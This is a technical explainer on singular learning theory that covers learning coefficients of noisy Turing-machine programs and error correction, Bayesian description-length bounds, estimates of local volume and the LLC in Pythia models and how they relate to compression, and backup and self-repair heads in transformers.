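A machine that works through a program one step at a time can't use this kind of parallelism. Gacs (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, notes that theories of reliable serial computers have to assume that part of the machine never fails. Murfet and Troiani face the same problem in their noisy Turing machine. An error in the last step can change the output, and no later step can correct it. They therefore choose in advance which errors are possible and calculate λ only for those. They warn that whether adding error correction to a program lowers λ depends on this choice.

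## What has been proved for programs, and is a flat program a short one?

The idea of placing programs in a continuous space predates Murfet's post. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) gave a physical reason for it in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. No real computer holds a perfect logical state, because a stored symbol corresponds to a stable condition of a physical system, such as a magnetic memory, whose microscopic state constantly changes. They built a continuous space that contains ordinary programs as isolated points and treated learning as a search through that space for a program that reproduces given outputs.

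Murfet and Troiani (April 2025, revised September 2026) use the same kind of space to connect a program's internal structure with the shape of the loss around it.

### A program with a noisy table

A Turing machine reads one symbol of its tape at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its program is a table with a row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row lists the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal machine runs the program by scanning the table for the row that matches the current symbol and state, then following that row's instructions.

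In the noisy version, each instruction may reach the universal machine as any of its other possible values. Each of these errors has its own probability, and the probabilities are the coordinates of the continuous space. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows. Each row allows two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves, so there are 30 probabilities in total. With s symbols and q states, there are sq(s + q). The input is free of errors, and so is the part of each row that the machine compares with the current symbol and state.

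The final state can depend on one instruction by several routes. Suppose the instruction, which is a row of the machine's table, determines the machine's state after the first step. In the second step, the universal machine compares that state with every row of the table, and each comparison is a separate route from the original instruction to the output. Murfet and Troiani give each route an independent reading of the instruction. They derive this rule from linear logic, a formal system that tracks how many times a proof uses each assumption, but they say one could list the routes directly without the logic.

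An error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, is a record of which readings fail and what wrong value each failed reading returns. Once we fix the input and the syndrome, the computation is deterministic, so we can check whether the output is right. As in the previous section, the loss is the square of the chance of a wrong output, but here we average it over the inputs.

### Influence functions and the Hessian

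Each kind of misreading, such as reading "move right" as "stay" in a particular row, has an influence function g(x). This is the number of syndromes with exactly one error, of that kind, that make the output wrong on input x. It is also the rate at which the chance of a wrong output rises as the chance of that misreading rises from zero. The influence is 1 if the machine reads an instruction once and misreading it always makes the output wrong. It is 0 if the machine reads an entry three times and takes a majority vote, because a single misreading doesn't change the result.

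If the chances w₁, w₂, … are small, the chance of a wrong output on input x is about w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + …. The loss H averages the square of this sum over the inputs, which gives the Hessian at the program:

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 × the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs.

A mixed second derivative is therefore nonzero only if the two kinds of misreading can affect the output for the same input. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with a separate part of its table. An error in one part cannot affect the output for inputs from the other group, so all the mixed derivatives between the two parts are zero. These zeros form blocks in the Hessian that correspond to the program's division into branches.

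The loss curves in every direction only if the influence functions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The previous section's program with three entries that must all be right has three identical influence functions, so its loss curves in only one direction. The number of curved directions cannot exceed the number of different inputs, since each influence function is a list with one number per input.

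### The theorem on error correction

Murfet and Troiani extend the Hessian formula to derivatives of every order, which depend on syndromes with more than one error. From this they obtain their result on error correction, Corollary 7.2. Choose a set of allowed kinds of misreading, a of them, and fix the chances of all the others at zero. If the program still gives the right output on every input whenever at most C readings fail, then its learning coefficient on the allowed errors satisfies

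λ ≤ a/(2(C + 1)).

The scaling argument for stored copies in the previous section also explains this bound. The loss stays within the tolerance ε as long as every allowed chance is below a constant times ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The settings that meet this condition form an a-dimensional cube with volume proportional to ε^(a/(2(C+1))). The good region contains this cube, so its volume cannot shrink faster than the cube's as ε decreases.

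For example, if the program corrects one error and ε is 0.0001, the side of the cube is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. With 24 allowed misreadings, that makes the cube 10^24 times larger and saves 80 bits. If we extended the weaker estimate in Murfet's earlier post to several entries, it would give a/(C + 2), which is 8 here, compared with 6 from the corollary.

The corollary gives error-correcting programs an advantage only when the allowed errors are restricted. In the full space of noisy programs, where every misreading is allowed, C is zero for any program with more than one state because nothing can correct an error in the last step. The bound is then half the number of parameters, the same as for a regular model.

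The result is also only an upper bound on λ, so it can't show that one program is flatter than another. A program without error correction might have a small λ for other reasons. Correcting one error can even raise the bound if the extra instructions more than double the number of allowed misreadings.

In the previous section's simpler calculation, an unprotected voter lowered λ when it served many entries. Murfet and Troiani consider it an important open question whether error correction can produce a net reduction in λ for Turing machines when the correcting instructions are themselves subject to error. They add that the answer would affect which kinds of program a Bayesian learner assigns high probability.

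### A machine that looks for an A

Their worked example is a machine called detectA, which decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It uses three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states (reject and accept), so it has the 30 kinds of misreading counted above. It starts in the reject state on the first letter. If it reads B, it moves right and continues. If it reads A, it enters the accept state and stays where it is. Murfet and Troiani run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, and assume all six are equally likely.

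On the input BA, the machine should move right from the B and find the A. The universal machine then compares the symbol it has found with all six rows, using a separate reading of the move for each comparison. Suppose one of these readings returns "stay" instead of "move right", so the symbol appears to be B in that comparison. If the comparison is with the row for A in the reject state, the universal machine misses the match, and the program never enters the accept state. If it is with the row for B in the reject state, there is a second match, which overwrites the right answer. The mistake has no effect in the other four comparisons, so its influence on the input BA is 2.

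Only six kinds of misreading can make an output wrong on their own. The last column lists the values of their influence functions.

| Row (symbol, state) | Misreading | Inputs it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | enters "accept" instead of "reject" | B: 1 |
| A, reject | enters "reject" instead of "accept" | BA: 1 |
| A, accept | enters "reject" instead of "accept" | A: 1, AB: 1, AA: 1 |
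| B, reject | enters "accept" instead of "reject" | B: 1, BA: 1, BB: 2 |
| B, reject | stays instead of moving right | BA: 2 |
| B, reject | moves left instead of right | BA: 1 |

Three of the six affect only the input BA, so their influence functions are multiples of one another and together give one curved direction. The other three give one each, so the loss curves in four of the 30 directions. Six inputs allow at most six curved directions, though Murfet and Troiani call the result remarkable.

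None of the remaining 24 kinds of misreading can make an output wrong on its own. If we allow only these, the program corrects one error, and the corollary gives λ ≤ 24/4 = 6, compared with 12 for a program that corrects none. The program doesn't correct every pair of errors, because on the input A it gives the wrong answer if it appears to have written a B and then misreads the state in the row for B in the accept state.

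"Correct" overstates what the machine does, because it contains no vote and no check. Sixteen of the 24 misreadings are harmless because they affect only the written symbol or the move in rows that the machine can use only in its second step, after which only the state matters. With more steps, some of these instructions could affect the output.

Bounding λ directly for this machine gives a much lower bound than the corollary does. If none of the six misreadings in the table occurs, the output can be wrong only if the machine misreads "accept" as "reject" in the row for a blank or the row for B in the accept state. So if these two chances are below about √ε, the loss stays within a constant multiple of ε, whatever the other 22 allowed chances are. The good region's volume therefore shrinks no faster than ε, so λ is at most 1 on the allowed errors.

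In the full space, each of the six misreadings in the table must also have a chance of about √ε or less. This puts λ between 3 and 4, whereas a regular model with 30 parameters would have a λ of 15. Curvature alone would give 2, half the number of curved directions, which is too low because the misreading chances can't be negative. Moving along either of two directions without curvature would raise the chance of one misreading and lower the chance of another, which is impossible at a program where every misreading chance is already zero.

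### Length and flatness

Every program with three symbols and two states has a table of six rows. Each row has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible sets of instructions, so writing out any such table takes 25 bits. Two of these tables that give the same outputs can still have different learning coefficients. A Bayesian learner with enough data will prefer the flatter one, so its preference cannot depend on length alone. Murfet and Troiani expect some of the lower-order terms in the free energy to be significant for programs too.

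Their explanation is that many continuous versions of programming will show some link between λ and program length, because unused bits often make the loss degenerate. We can derive one direction of this link in their version. If a correct run never uses some of the rows, misreadings in those rows can matter only if another error comes first. Suppose a program uses k rows on the given inputs, in a space with s symbols and q states. Keeping the k(s + q) chances of error in those rows small is enough to keep the output right, so λ is at most k(s + q)/2. The detectA machine uses four of its six rows, so its λ is at most 10.

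A program that needs few instructions is therefore flatter than most others that fit in the same table. But a flat program need not be short. Adding a shared voter to a program makes it longer, yet in the earlier example it also roughly halved λ. Every instruction in such a program has a purpose, and the program is flat because of how it uses them. Degeneracy can come from unused space or from protection against errors, and only unused space goes with a shorter program in any ordinary sense.

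Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of how short a program can be, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result on a given universal machine. In 2021, Clift and colleagues related the learning coefficient λ to it and suggested that λ could serve as a refined measure of complexity. However, Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, shared by every program that computes it, while the local learning coefficient is a property of one particular program.

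### Counting programs instead of error chances

Another way to apply the counting argument to programs is to count the programs themselves. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning over all the programs of a universal machine. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length, and the learner adjusts the weights as data arrive. No computer can carry out this procedure in full.

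*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) starts instead from equal weights on all strings of a fixed length and shows that short programs still get more total weight. Suppose the strings have 100 bits and a program needs only the first 30. The other 70 bits can take any value, so 2^70 of the 2^100 strings run the program, or one in 2^30. The same calculation gave the number of bits needed to locate a good region.

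There are 18^6 = 34,012,224 six-row tables, few enough to count those that work, and 688,905 of them (2.0%) give the right answer on all six inputs within two steps. Locating a working table therefore takes 5.6 bits, while writing one out takes 25 bits. Most of the difference comes from instructions that have no effect on these inputs. The count includes tables that work in quite different ways, such as some that enter the accept state when they read B and leave it later.

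Bushnaq bounds the total prediction error of a learner of this kind, measured in bits, for yes-or-no labels. If a program of length K generates the labels probabilistically from the inputs, the learner's expected total error is at most K bits more than the unavoidable randomness of the labels. He then restricts the learner to programs that run within a set amount of time and memory, which makes the learner computable in principle. If the program that generates the labels is too slow to qualify, the learner's error is at most the error of any qualifying program plus that program's length.

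### The same bound for a neural network

In a neural network, a setting of the weights takes the place of the program. Bushnaq assumes a uniform prior on a cube of weight settings, though he says that other priors, such as Gaussians, also work. For any setting w* and tolerance ε, he proves that the expected total error of a Bayesian learner on N labels is at most

(the total error of w*) + Nε + C(w*, ε),

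where C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the cube occupied by settings that behave like w*. To behave like w*, a setting must give every possible label a log-probability within ε of the one that w* gives it, on every possible input.

The proof has three steps:

- The total error of a Bayesian learner is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the labels together, averaged over the prior.
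- Leaving out every setting that doesn't behave like w* can only lower this average, and so can only raise the error.
- Each remaining setting gives the N labels a probability at least 2^(−Nε) times as high as w* does, and together these settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior.

Multiplying the two factors and taking the logarithm gives the two extra terms. A smaller ε reduces the first term but increases C, so the best ε depends on the number of labels, as in the two-part code.

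C resembles the number of bits needed to locate a good region, but it differs from the local volume of the earlier sections in two ways. First, it uses the worst case instead of an average. A setting that agrees with w* on every ordinary photograph but not on one strange image doesn't count, which makes the region smaller and C larger. Bushnaq notes that excluding inputs the network will never receive can tighten the bound. Second, the region doesn't have to be connected to w*. For example, the 100 hidden units in a layer can be put in 100! orders without changing the function. If the corresponding regions don't overlap, counting them all makes C 525 bits lower than counting only one.

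Because of the worst-case rule, the bound holds without any assumption about where the inputs come from. Singular learning theory assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq gives the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to label animals indoors, which violates that assumption.

The guarantee for such a case is weaker than it may sound. Suppose C is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.01, and the learner sees 10,000 outdoor pictures followed by 100 indoor ones. Its total error can exceed that of w* by at most 1,101 bits. But the bound allows nearly all of this excess to fall on the indoor pictures, at about 11 bits each, while random guessing gives an error of only 1 bit per picture. The learner also receives the correct label after every prediction and updates its weights, so the result doesn't apply to a network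 that stops learning before it encounters the new inputs.

### Does the answer depend on the machine?

Changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. If machine A can simulate machine B, any program for B also runs on A once we add the simulator, whose length is the same for every program. Bushnaq shows that his time-limited learner keeps this property, provided the new machine has enough time and memory. A program that takes t steps on one machine may need a multiple of t log t steps on the other. He expects the simulator to be short for most machines people would consider using.

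He would like a similar translation between programs and neural networks, with the architecture in the role of the universal machine, and he divides the problem into two conjectures. The first is that a learner that uses programs does about as well as one that uses networks, with an overhead equal to the length of a description of the architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine can simulate any network to a chosen precision. The shared list of random settings from the earlier section suggests why the overhead might be so small. A program could contain the architecture, a generator of random settings and the list position of a setting that works. Specifying that position takes about C bits, so a network function that occupies a large share of the weight settings would have a short program.

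The second conjecture is the reverse, that a function with a short program also occupies a large share of the weight settings. Bushnaq believes this is false for architectures in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials resemble random programs. At first he expected the conjecture to hold for any architecture that can simulate a time-limited universal machine, such as a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. The proof turned out harder than he thought, and he leaves open whether the architecture needs another property.

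The learning coefficient of a noisy program has no known equivalent of the constant. Suppose a universal machine has a built-in voting mechanism that reads every instruction three times and uses the majority value. The mechanism never fails and is not part of any program's table. A program with 100 entries that must all be right would then have a λ of 25 instead of 50, even though its table is the same. The difference in description length is about 25 log₂ n bits for n examples, which is 332 bits for 10,000 examples and 498 for a million. Because this difference keeps growing with n, no fixed number of bits can bound it.

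Murfet and Troiani describe a more selective case, in which a universal machine recognises part of a particular program, looks up the result in its own table and skips the computation. Errors in the skipped instructions would then have no effect, and the shape of the loss would not reflect how that part of the program works. They conclude that a program's internal structure depends on both the code and the machine that runs it. Some features of the loss may be similar across all reasonable universal machines, as Kolmogorov complexity is, but they know of no theory that shows this and are unsure what such a theory could claim.

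## How is the count measured in real networks, and does it predict compression?

A real network has too many possible settings for a computer to check them all, as it can with the 34 million tables of the small program in the previous section. Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, has 2^496,000,000 possible settings if each weight takes 16 bits. Random draws from the prior don't help either, because practically none would land in the good region. Researchers therefore start from the trained setting and explore its surroundings.

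### Measuring the region with rays

Scherlis and Belrose adapt a method that Huang and colleagues used for loss regions. They pick a random direction from the trained setting and search along it for the distance r at which the KL divergence from the trained network reaches the cutoff. Each step of the search only requires running the network on some test inputs. With d weights, the volume of the region is

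V = k_d × (the average of r^d over all directions),

where k_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a volume under a Gaussian prior, they replace r^d with an integral of the prior density along the ray.

The formula is exact if straight lines from the trained setting reach every point of the region without leaving it. But the average is very hard to estimate. Suppose the region is an ellipse with half-widths of 1 and 10, so its area is 31.4 and the average of r² is 10. Half of all directions give an r² below 1.98, so any one of them alone would put the area below 6.2. The average reaches 10 only because a few directions close to the long axis give much larger values.

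The problem gets much worse with more weights. Suppose there are 1,000, and the region has a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the others. Nearly every random ray points in a direction that mixes all the axes, so its r is close to 1.41. The region has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.16, so the volume estimated from a typical ray is about 350 orders of magnitude too small. Even the best estimate from 3,000 rays would probably be more than 300 orders of magnitude too small. In general, the typical r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, while the volume depends on their geometric mean, which is larger.

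Scherlis and Belrose show that their estimate of the volume has at most a one in 10^m chance of being too high by m orders of magnitude. They therefore treat it as a lower bound, and if two versions of the method disagree, they trust the one that gives the larger volume. In practice, the estimate is almost equal to the value from the longest ray.

To find longer rays, they use preconditioning, which stretches the random directions toward the flatter axes and then corrects for the uneven sampling. For the ellipse, they would multiply the long-axis part of each direction by √10 and divide the short-axis part by √10. After the correction, every ray gives exactly the right area. For a quadratic loss, the ideal stretch along each principal direction is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature in that direction.

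The full Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so Scherlis and Belrose precondition with approximate curvatures along each weight, taken from numbers that the optimiser Adam already stores. For Pythia 31M and an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, this gave estimates several standard deviations above most of those made without preconditioning. Drawing more rays without preconditioning would probably not have closed the gap. In a network with only 4,810 weights, they could also try the full Hessian. It barely helped, but using only its diagonal worked well, which they found surprising. They say it is still unclear how close any of their estimates are to the true volume.

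Fan and colleagues reply that numerical errors don't matter if the differences between minima are larger. This is reasonable when the differences are large, but the errors can also vary between minima. They point out that random directions can happen to line up with the flat axes of a small region and make it look larger than others.

### A network that costs more to locate than to store

The estimate for Pythia 31M is one in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits, which is about 39 bits per weight. It uses a cutoff of 0.01 nats and 20 text passages totaling 10,926 tokens (words or parts of words). A file storing the weights at 16 bits each would take only 0.5 billion bits, and one at 32 bits each would take 1.0 billion.

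The weights don't need nearly this much precision. Thirty-nine bits would specify each weight to about one part in 400 billion, while a 16-bit number has only three or four significant digits.

Underestimating the volume explains part of the excess. In the example with 1,000 weights, the typical ray overestimates the description length by 1.2 bits per weight, and the error would be 4.5 bits per weight if the half-widths were 1 and 1,000. Preconditioning removes some of this error, but the rays still miss any part of the region that lies around a bend.

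The prior can add even more, as in the earlier example of a weight near 10 that took more bits to locate than to store. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, a weight x standard deviations from zero takes about 0.72x² more bits to locate than a weight at zero that needs the same precision. If trained weights were typically five initial standard deviations from zero, this would add 18 bits per weight.

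The small number of test passages has the opposite effect. It makes the region look larger than it would with more text, because a change that affects the network only on other texts counts as harmless. Overall, 1.2 billion bits is an estimate of the description length under one particular prior, and it is probably too high. The stored file shows that a shorter description of the same network exists.

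### Estimating the learning coefficient by sampling

The usual method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't measure any volume. Lau and colleagues sample settings near the trained setting w₀ and calculate how much higher their loss is on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀).

Here n is the number of training examples, and β is the inverse temperature. The sampler should draw parameter settings w with probability density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w₀|²). A larger β keeps the samples at lower losses, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w₀.

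The formula follows from the volume law. If the volume of the good region is proportional to ε^λ, the volume with a loss rise close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights this volume by exp(−nβε), so the average rise is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the loss w² with 10,000 examples and the recommended β = 1/ln n, the average rise is 0.00046 and nβ is 1,086, so their product is about ½, the correct value of λ.

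To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights to

w − (s/2)(nβg + γ(w − w₀)) + √s z,

where s is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples, and z is random Gaussian noise. The gradient pushes the weights toward lower loss, while the noise pushes them in random directions. In flat directions, the noise can carry them a long way before the loss rises.

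Testing the method requires networks whose λ is known, and deep linear networks are the main example. They multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, like a larger version of the two-weight network that outputs w₁w₂x. They can only compute linear functions, but their losses are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024, and Lau and colleagues found that their estimates agreed with it for networks of up to 100 million weights. In randomly generated networks, the true λ tended to fall as the number of layers grew, even though the number of weights rose.

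The formula gives the lowest λ among perfect solutions, while Lau and colleagues estimated λ at randomly chosen ones, where the true value could be higher. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions where λ was known exactly. They tested five samplers on the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to about 100 million weights, and on less degenerate ones in networks of up to about 10,000. Every sampler could give accurate averages at some step size, but plain SGLD often broke down at the step sizes where its average was accurate. It also consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions. Two samplers that adapt the step size to each weight were more reliable overall, but they overestimated λ at the less degenerate solutions.

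No theorem guarantees that these samplers work on such networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the gradient grows as the cube of the distance. A step that is too large can land where the gradient is much larger, which makes the next step larger still.

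Lau and colleagues say the step size matters most in practice. If it is too small or the run is too short, the samples stay too close to w₀ and the estimate is too low. If the step size is too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high. A large γ can mask the effect of the loss, but a small one can let the sampler move to a solution with lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. In a four-layer language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious sign of error, while one of the adaptive samplers failed obviously when the step size was too large.

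Exact values for more realistic networks would help check the estimates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that general formulas are largely unknown even for three-layer networks and derives an upper bound instead. Such a bound can show that an estimate is too high, but not that it is too low.

### Two exponents that disagree

Scherlis and Belrose also measured how the local volume changes with the cutoff. For Pythia 31M, the volume shrank roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power d/2, which is about 15.5 million. The image classifier also had an exponent of about d/2 for cutoffs between 0.00001 and 0.01. An exponent of d/2 is the classical value for a loss that curves in every direction. In contrast, Urdshals and colleagues report LLC estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of weights. For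 Pythia 31M, halving the cutoff would add 15.5 million bits under the ray-based estimate but only a few hundred under the LLC estimate.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest two explanations. They measured KL divergence, which may be less degenerate than the training loss, and they used a Gaussian prior, which limits how far the region extends in flat directions.

The choice of KL divergence probably matters, because many weight changes alter a network's outputs but not its average loss. But some changes to a transformer's weights leave all of its outputs the same, and these should lower the exponent for both measures.

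The prior is a less convincing explanation. It limits the range of a weight that has no effect, but the limit is the same at every cutoff, so the weight still adds nothing to the exponent.

The ray method itself could also produce an exponent of d/2. Suppose that 500 of a network's 1,000 weights have no effect and the loss curves equally along the others, so the true exponent is 250. Almost every random ray has about half of its squared length in the directions that matter, so r shrinks as √ε and the estimate shrinks as ε^500. Stretching the directions by the same amounts at every cutoff doesn't change the estimated exponent, unless the rays become long enough for the prior to cut them off. A measured exponent of d/2 is therefore weak evidence that a network has no degenerate directions.

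The sampling settings also limit the LLC estimates. Urdshals and colleagues fix nβ at 30 because β = 1/ln n made the estimates unstable in their experiments. Each 100 in the estimate then corresponds to an average loss increase of 3.3 nats, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. An estimate of 15.5 million would require the samples' average loss to be more than 500,000 nats above the trained network's loss.

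These estimates therefore describe parameter settings that perform far worse than the trained network, not the limit of small tolerance that defines λ. Urdshals and colleagues list the low values as a serious problem. They use the estimates only to compare checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, and assume that temperature does not distort those comparisons.

The true exponent could lie anywhere between the two results. Scherlis and Belrose propose checking this by running the sampler at a series of temperatures and combining the results into a volume. This would be much slower than using rays, but it could show how much the rays underestimate the region's volume.

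### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues proved that a code exists in which the cost of describing the model depends on λ, but the proof doesn't cover practical compression methods such as quantisation. They connect the two with an informal argument. If we round every weight to a grid with spacing h, each grid point represents a cube of volume h^d. The cube around a good setting can fit inside the good region only if its volume is no larger than the region's, which is about ε^λ. If we set the two volumes equal and take logarithms, we get

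bits per weight = log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

A cube with a small enough volume can still stick out of a thin region, as in the earlier example of two weights whose sum had to be nearly zero, so the formula gives a rough lower limit for ordinary rounding.

Researchers tested the relationship by rounding the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They clamped each weight to a range from −m to m and rounded it to one of a set of evenly spaced values, choosing m to keep the loss as low as possible. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This number increased with the estimated LLC. Over part of training, a straight line fitted to each model accounted for about 98% or more of the variation (R² of about 0.98 or more).

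However, the formula predicts that the number of bits grows linearly with λ, so the number of levels should grow exponentially. Their fits instead use a straight line for the number of levels. The data may not be able to distinguish linear from exponential growth. If the number of levels is spread evenly over a twofold range, a straight line fits its logarithm with an R² of 0.99. The high R² is therefore evidence of a steady relationship, but not of the particular one they derived.

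The tolerance of 0.5 nats is also far from the limit of small ε. A loss increase of that size lowers the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct next token by 39%, and it is 50 times the cutoff that Scherlis and Belrose use. Urdshals and colleagues chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend at about that point, and they report that other tolerances gave qualitatively similar results.

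At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight. With an LLC of 300 and 6.9 billion weights, this is 0.00000004 bits, whereas rounding each weight to one of three levels takes 1.6 bits. The formula leaves out a constant factor in the volume, which can't be ignored at this tolerance, and the LLC estimates are probably too low. The experiment can therefore only test whether checkpoints with a higher LLC estimate need more levels, not confirm the predicted size of a compressed model.

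Even that comparison covers only part of training. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training appeared unstable. They dropped the step 90,000 checkpoint for the models with 14 million and 70 million weights because their rounding method failed on it. They also excluded some of the remaining points from the straight-line fits.

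A bigger problem is that the LLC and the number of levels both increase during training. Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of levels against the training step and got curves similar to those for the LLC. Many other quantities that rise steadily during training would also correlate with the number of levels. A stronger test would compare networks that have trained for the same length of time but have different LLCs.

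### Factorisation, noise and pruning

The same paper compares the LLC with several other ways of compressing or disturbing the models.

| Change to the model | Measurement | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise loss | Levels needed | Rises, nearly linearly over part of training |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Levels needed | Rises, but straight lines fit less well |
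| Factorising weight matrices | Share of parameters needed | Mostly rises |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Largest tolerable noise | Mostly falls |
| Equal noise on every weight | Largest tolerable noise | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | Rise in loss | Not compared |

Factorisation replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones. For example, keeping 100 of the 1,000 components of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix reduces a million numbers to 200,100. Urdshals and colleagues factorised matrices only in selected layers. Checkpoints with a higher LLC generally had to keep more parameters, but for the largest model the share that had to be kept levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising. The researchers suggest that a tolerance of 0.5 may be too low for these late checkpoints, whose loss curves bend at a rise of 1 to 1.5.

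The noise experiments test flatness more directly, because they measure how far the weights can move in random directions. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with a higher LLC tolerated less of it, as expected. The relationship was more complicated when every weight received equal noise, which matches ordinary distance in parameter space. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that the weights changed in size during training. If so, the same amount of noise would be a smaller relative error at some checkpoints than at others.

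For pruning, they removed randomly chosen attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) and then retrained the model for 1,000 steps. The resulting curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC. Retraining also moves the remaining weights to a new setting, so this test doesn't measure how much the original setting can change before the loss rises.

### Compression tests from 2026

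Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, compare the number of weights that survive one round of pruning with the number of directions in parameter space needed to recover the network's performance to within a tolerance. They start with the directions that change the network's behaviour most. Once the network has mastered its task, the number of directions levels off, but the number of surviving weights keeps growing.

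They conclude that the degeneracy is spread over combinations of weights, so removing individual weights or neurons can't make full use of it. The earlier example of 100 weights that affect the output only through their sum has the same property, since setting any nonzero weight to zero changes the output. In principle, a model can therefore be compressed much further than pruning allows.

The number of bits a model needs depends on the compression format as well as on its weights. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) finds that the damage from quantisation appears at a threshold number of bits. This threshold depends on the group size, the number of weights that share a rounding scale. A quadratic loss would also produce a fairly sudden change, since removing one bit doubles the rounding step and roughly quadruples the rise in loss.

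Across twelve public models, the same paper finds that pruning and quantisation harm capabilities unevenly and in no fixed order. A single LLC estimate from the average loss on general text can't predict which capability a model will lose first. Urdshals and colleagues argue that limits on compression should depend on the data, because much of a model's capacity may store memorised text that a particular capability doesn't need. For a model that only has to solve mathematics problems, the good region would contain every nearby setting at which the model still solves them, even if it could no longer do anything else.

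## Do trained networks contain error-correcting structure?

A network that still works after its weights are rounded may be correcting errors, or many of its weights may do nothing. To distinguish these cases, we can make random, independent changes to weights that the network uses and measure the KL divergence between its old and new outputs. Normally the outputs change in proportion to the weight changes and the divergence in proportion to their square, so halving the changes divides the divergence by about 4. In a network that corrects errors, the divergence should fall faster. For the program that reads an entry three times and takes a vote, halving the chance of a misread divides the loss by about 16.

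Extra copies alone don't pass this test. If a network averages 100 copies of a value, each with an independent error of 1%, the average is off by about 0.1%, and halving the individual errors only halves the error in the average. The network also needs a step that removes small errors, such as a threshold. A threshold can absorb small changes without any copies, so a further check is to disable some of the copies. If redundancy protects the output, this should weaken the protection.

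Robustness to noisy inputs is different from robustness to errors in the weights. Suppose a network averages 100 noisy inputs and multiplies the result by one weight. Averaging reduces the input noise tenfold, but a 1% error in the weight still changes the output by 1%. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs. To test whether recovery depends on certain attention heads, it makes those heads attend equally to all earlier tokens. This test doesn't show how precisely the weights must be set.

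Noise in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, is more closely related to this question, but fresh noise at every step can average out, unlike an error in a stored weight. Removing a whole component is a single very large change, and a network can keep working afterwards even if it doesn't correct small errors.

### Backup heads

Murfet suggested in 2024 that backup heads in transformers might be an example of error correction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had found them in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by studying how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Some attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all of them reduced the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the two names by only 5%, because other heads took over. The paper labelled the eight most influential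 of these other heads as backups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing three name-mover heads changed the gap, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

A backup can replace a missing head without correcting small errors in it. Suppose a main head should contribute 1, and a backup contributes 2 × (0.5 − a) when the main head's contribution a is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. If we remove the main head, the backup supplies the full 1. But if the main head contributes 0.99, the backup contributes nothing and the whole error of 0.01 reaches the output.

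Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on an intact network cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Small changes to such a backup's weights have no effect while the main heads work, so these weights add to the local volume just as unused weights do.

### Compensation in proportion

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text in several families of models. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. Later components often made up for part of the head's lost contribution, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded that contribution.

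Some of this repair was a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signal to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the signal, so the rescaling amplifies everything else. If the correct token has a logit of 15, amplifying it by 2% adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they warned against treating the figure as precise.

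They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's contribution and cancel less after the head is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that behave similarly and reports that backup heads use a different mechanism.

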